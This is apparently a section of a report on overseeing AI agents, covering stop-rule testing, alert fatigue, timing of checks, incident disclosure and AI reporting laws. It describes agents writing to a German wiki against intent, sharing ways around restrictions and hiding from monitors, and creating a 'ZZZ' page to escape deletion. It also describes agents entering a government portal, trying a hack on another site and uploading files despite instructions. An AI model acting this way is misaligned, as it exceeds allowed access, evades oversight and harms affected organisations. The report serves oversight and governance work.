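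Wrongful stops can be measured, as with the airline gates, and *ReplayRCA* (2026) extends this measurement to live oversight. A model watches an agent in a simulated office and must decide before each irreversible action whether to let it proceed. It can intervene once per run, by replacing the pending action with another. The scoring penalises it for missing a mistake and for disrupting an agent that would have succeeded. Any test of stop rules needs both penalties, because without the second an overseer could score perfectly by stopping everything.

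The best-known figures on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many, come from hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The effect may be much larger or smaller for people who oversee AI agents.

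If software pauses a run whenever nobody finishes reviewing its alert within a time limit, an overloaded team will cause wrongful stops. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes, 12 alerts a day arrive at random times, and the only responder needs 20 minutes for each. After any alert, there is an 8% chance that another arrives within ten minutes. The responder can't finish the second alert within its 30 minutes, so the software pauses a run that nobody has finished examining. At 48 alerts a day, the chance is 28%. The company can reduce these pauses by adding responders or improving the monitor. Extending the limit would also reduce them, but it would let real violations run longer.

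### Before the action, during the run or afterwards

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to undo, and when an agent has broad powers, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. It places controls before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. Review after the run is a further option:

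| When people or software check | What they can prevent | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The action itself | Delay, and blocked legitimate actions | Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders |
| During the run | Later actions, but not completed ones | Constant monitoring, and wrongful pauses | Long runs of small steps that are mostly reversible |
| After the run | Repetition | The violation continues until someone looks | Reversible actions with low stakes, and violations nobody anticipated |

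Irreversible, high-stakes actions need a check beforehand because stopping the system during the run can come too late. OpenAI's monitor for customers, for example, works alongside the agent without holding up each action. An action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

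The monitor can automatically stop a conversation only when the customer's software preserves its context in certain ways. For other requests it sends an alert at most, and it doesn't monitor one of OpenAI's older interfaces at all. A status field showing a successful pause doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, so the customer has to check the state of the task itself. Alerts may arrive without a reason and never include a transcript, so the customer needs its own records to investigate.

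An agent can take many actions within a response time that sounds fast. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude averaged somewhere between 60 and 210 actions an hour. If staff needed 30 minutes to hear about a violation and another 30 to decide what to do, an agent working at that pace could take 60 to 210 actions in the meantime. That may be acceptable for the search and drafting steps of an office task, but it isn't for bank transfers.

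Partnership on AI counts sending messages and deleting data as irreversible, and treats actions through outside services as reversible only under certain conditions. Reading a file is harder to classify. If the assistant reads a confidential letter and tells an employee the lease date, the furniture company can end the conversation and delete the stored answer, but it can't make the employee forget the date. A check before retrieval therefore suits the legal folder, while a later review may be enough for a folder of old marketing drafts.

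Whether an irreversible action needs approval should depend on its stakes. An assistant can't unsend a meeting invitation, but requiring approval for each one would quickly teach staff to approve without reading. Partnership on AI's report also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people in charge. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026), Madhulika Srikumar, who worked on that report, and Nguyen conclude that mature systems for real-time monitoring do not yet exist at the scale on which companies are deploying agents. A company that can't monitor an agent live should give it fewer irreversible powers, because reviewing its traces afterwards will not make up for the missing control.

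### How a label can delay disclosure

After stopping a system, its operator has to decide whom to tell. How the operator classifies the event can determine how long this takes, as OpenAI's handling of a German wiki shows.

In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web searches found they could write to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. OpenAI had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers identified about 17,000 suspected agent edits there, in which agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. In June the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. In response, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted later.

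The edits stopped abruptly after the wiki received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. The public learned of the case only on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI's later statement did not give the date it learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, which does not address the allegation about executives.

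OpenAI said it had treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning a model failed to follow human intentions, and had already disclosed similar behaviour. It said it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because the break-in affected the security of OpenAI and others. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but accepts that the wiki case does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

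The distinction is useful for choosing a response team, since security engineers and researchers who train models have different skills, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to tell the people affected. The wiki's administrator was deleting thousands of unwanted pages and would have benefited from an explanation, whichever team at OpenAI was responsible for handling the problem.

Other critics objected to OpenAI's silence towards lawmakers. After the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. Yet the European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before the Reuters story, it had told a regulator about a case that the label kept from the public.

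The agent that got into the Services Australia portal had been researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, but the agent had reached combined health statistics and internal file names. TechSpot reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking 30 days to report its discovery and for sending the notice to a public mailbox. OpenAI replied that it had found the activity during a broader review of misaligned behaviour, and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. This doesn't explain the 30-day delay. Australia's government had to begin its own forensic investigation three months after the event, when some evidence could already have been lost.

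OpenAI was more open two weeks after that notice, on 25 September, when it disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found that they had read only public information. The research lab Transluce reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on an Education Department site, and failed. The department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI says that notifying an organisation doesn't mean that a security incident took place (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

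It is sensible for a company whose agent behaved unexpectedly to tell the affected organisation before anyone decides how to classify the event. The first message should give the times, the network addresses and accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, any passwords to replace, and a person to call. It should go to the organisation's security contact, and the company should telephone if it gets no reply within a day. But early notices will sometimes be wrong or trivial, and each one takes up the recipient's time. For example, some of the activity Transluce found on other government sites was not clearly OpenAI's.

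OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public about safety incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It will report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. OpenAI published six cases along with these rules. In one, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

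These deadlines still depend on which track someone chooses for the case. The slow track generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, who have the greatest need for early notice. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before finishing an investigation, but the framework would be stronger if it required private notice to the third party within a fixed time.

The six cases may also have taken a while to notice. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are accurate and "observed" means noticed, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the earliest case.

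### Reporting duties and when their clocks start

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines too, but they cover fewer events than the public discussion might suggest.

| Rule | Who must report | Event that starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
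| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models who have signed it | The developer becomes aware of the incident and its model's involvement | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
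| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The 15 days are the outer limit. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, which is another reason to save evidence before repairing anything.

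Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, requires reports "without undue delay". The code of practice sets the number of days for these models. News reports sometimes attribute deadlines to the wrong provision. Nolan, for instance, attributes limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55.

The table's wording for New York follows the governor's December 2025 description of the law. Under the bill the legislature passed that June, the reporting period could start earlier, when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The difference can be weeks if a company is slow to reach a formal conclusion, so a developer should work from the final amended text rather than a summary.

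Few silent boundary violations meet the definitions in these laws. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The wiki agents arguably came close to the fourth, since they shared advice on hiding from human monitors. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

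The European rules also have gaps. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which may exclude many internal evaluations. The furniture company's lease violation would not count as a serious incident, and an office search assistant isn't normally a high-risk system anyway. Europe's data protection law could matter more if the letters contained personal data. It requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

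All four duties in the table require a report to public authorities, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered. Meeting every deadline would therefore not have ensured that Services Australia or the wiki's administrator found out. A company's own triage procedure should require it to notify affected outsiders within a separate time limit.

Classification also affects when legal reporting deadlines start. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Staff first establish whether an event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, then analyse whether the law requires a report. This order is reasonable, but where the deadline runs only from the developer's determination that an incident occurred, each day spent on classification postpones it. The time limit for triage should therefore also cover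 the decision on whether the law requires a report.

### Whether a clock that starts at discovery discourages looking

A developer that never searches its traces may never discover a violation, so its deadline for notifying those affected may never start. OpenAI was criticised for its notice over Australia, but it might have given no notice at all if its own review had not found the access.

A simple model shows when searching pays. Suppose that a search costs K and is certain to find a violation, which then costs R to report. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders expose the violation with probability e, and the exposure costs the developer H. Considering only its own costs, the developer gains by searching when

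K + R < e × H.

With K at £0.2 million, R at £1 million and H at £5 million, searching pays only if the chance of exposure is above 24%. The model leaves out the harm that accumulates while a violation continues, which gives a responsible developer another reason to look. It also treats the chance of exposure, e, as fixed, although it varies widely. Outside researchers found the wiki edits because the edits were on a public website, but nobody outside the furniture company could see its assistant reading a letter.

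If the reporting deadline ran from the violation instead, a company that found an old violation would already be late and might prefer to say nothing. With a 15-day limit, for example, the Services Australia report would have been 39 days late by the time OpenAI became aware of the access.

A law could also start the reporting period when a careful company would have known about the violation. US health privacy rules treat a breach of patient data as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. New York's earlier wording about reasonable belief is weaker because it still requires the developer to have learned some of the facts. A diligence standard makes ignorance less useful as a defence, but regulators then have to decide what diligence means for a company with millions of traces.

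Requirements to keep logs make it possible to discover violations late. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months might not have been enough for Anthropic's January incident, which the company found between six and eight months later. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data about how their systems perform in use, which is closer to a duty to look for violations. Neither duty would apply to internal tests of general-purpose models, which produced most of the cases here.

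Logs don't help if nobody reads them, so someone independent has to check that the company does. An auditor can plant harmless violations and count how many the company reports, or compare the runs it searched with the runs it paid for. Employees can also expose what a company prefers not to examine. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious risks, but it does not require an independent audit.

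Auditors should examine the company's alert records as well as its confirmed violations. For each alert, they can measure the time from the first signal to the decision on whether it was an incident. An alert that has waited 60 days for a decision should count as a 60-day delay, even if the company never officially started counting.
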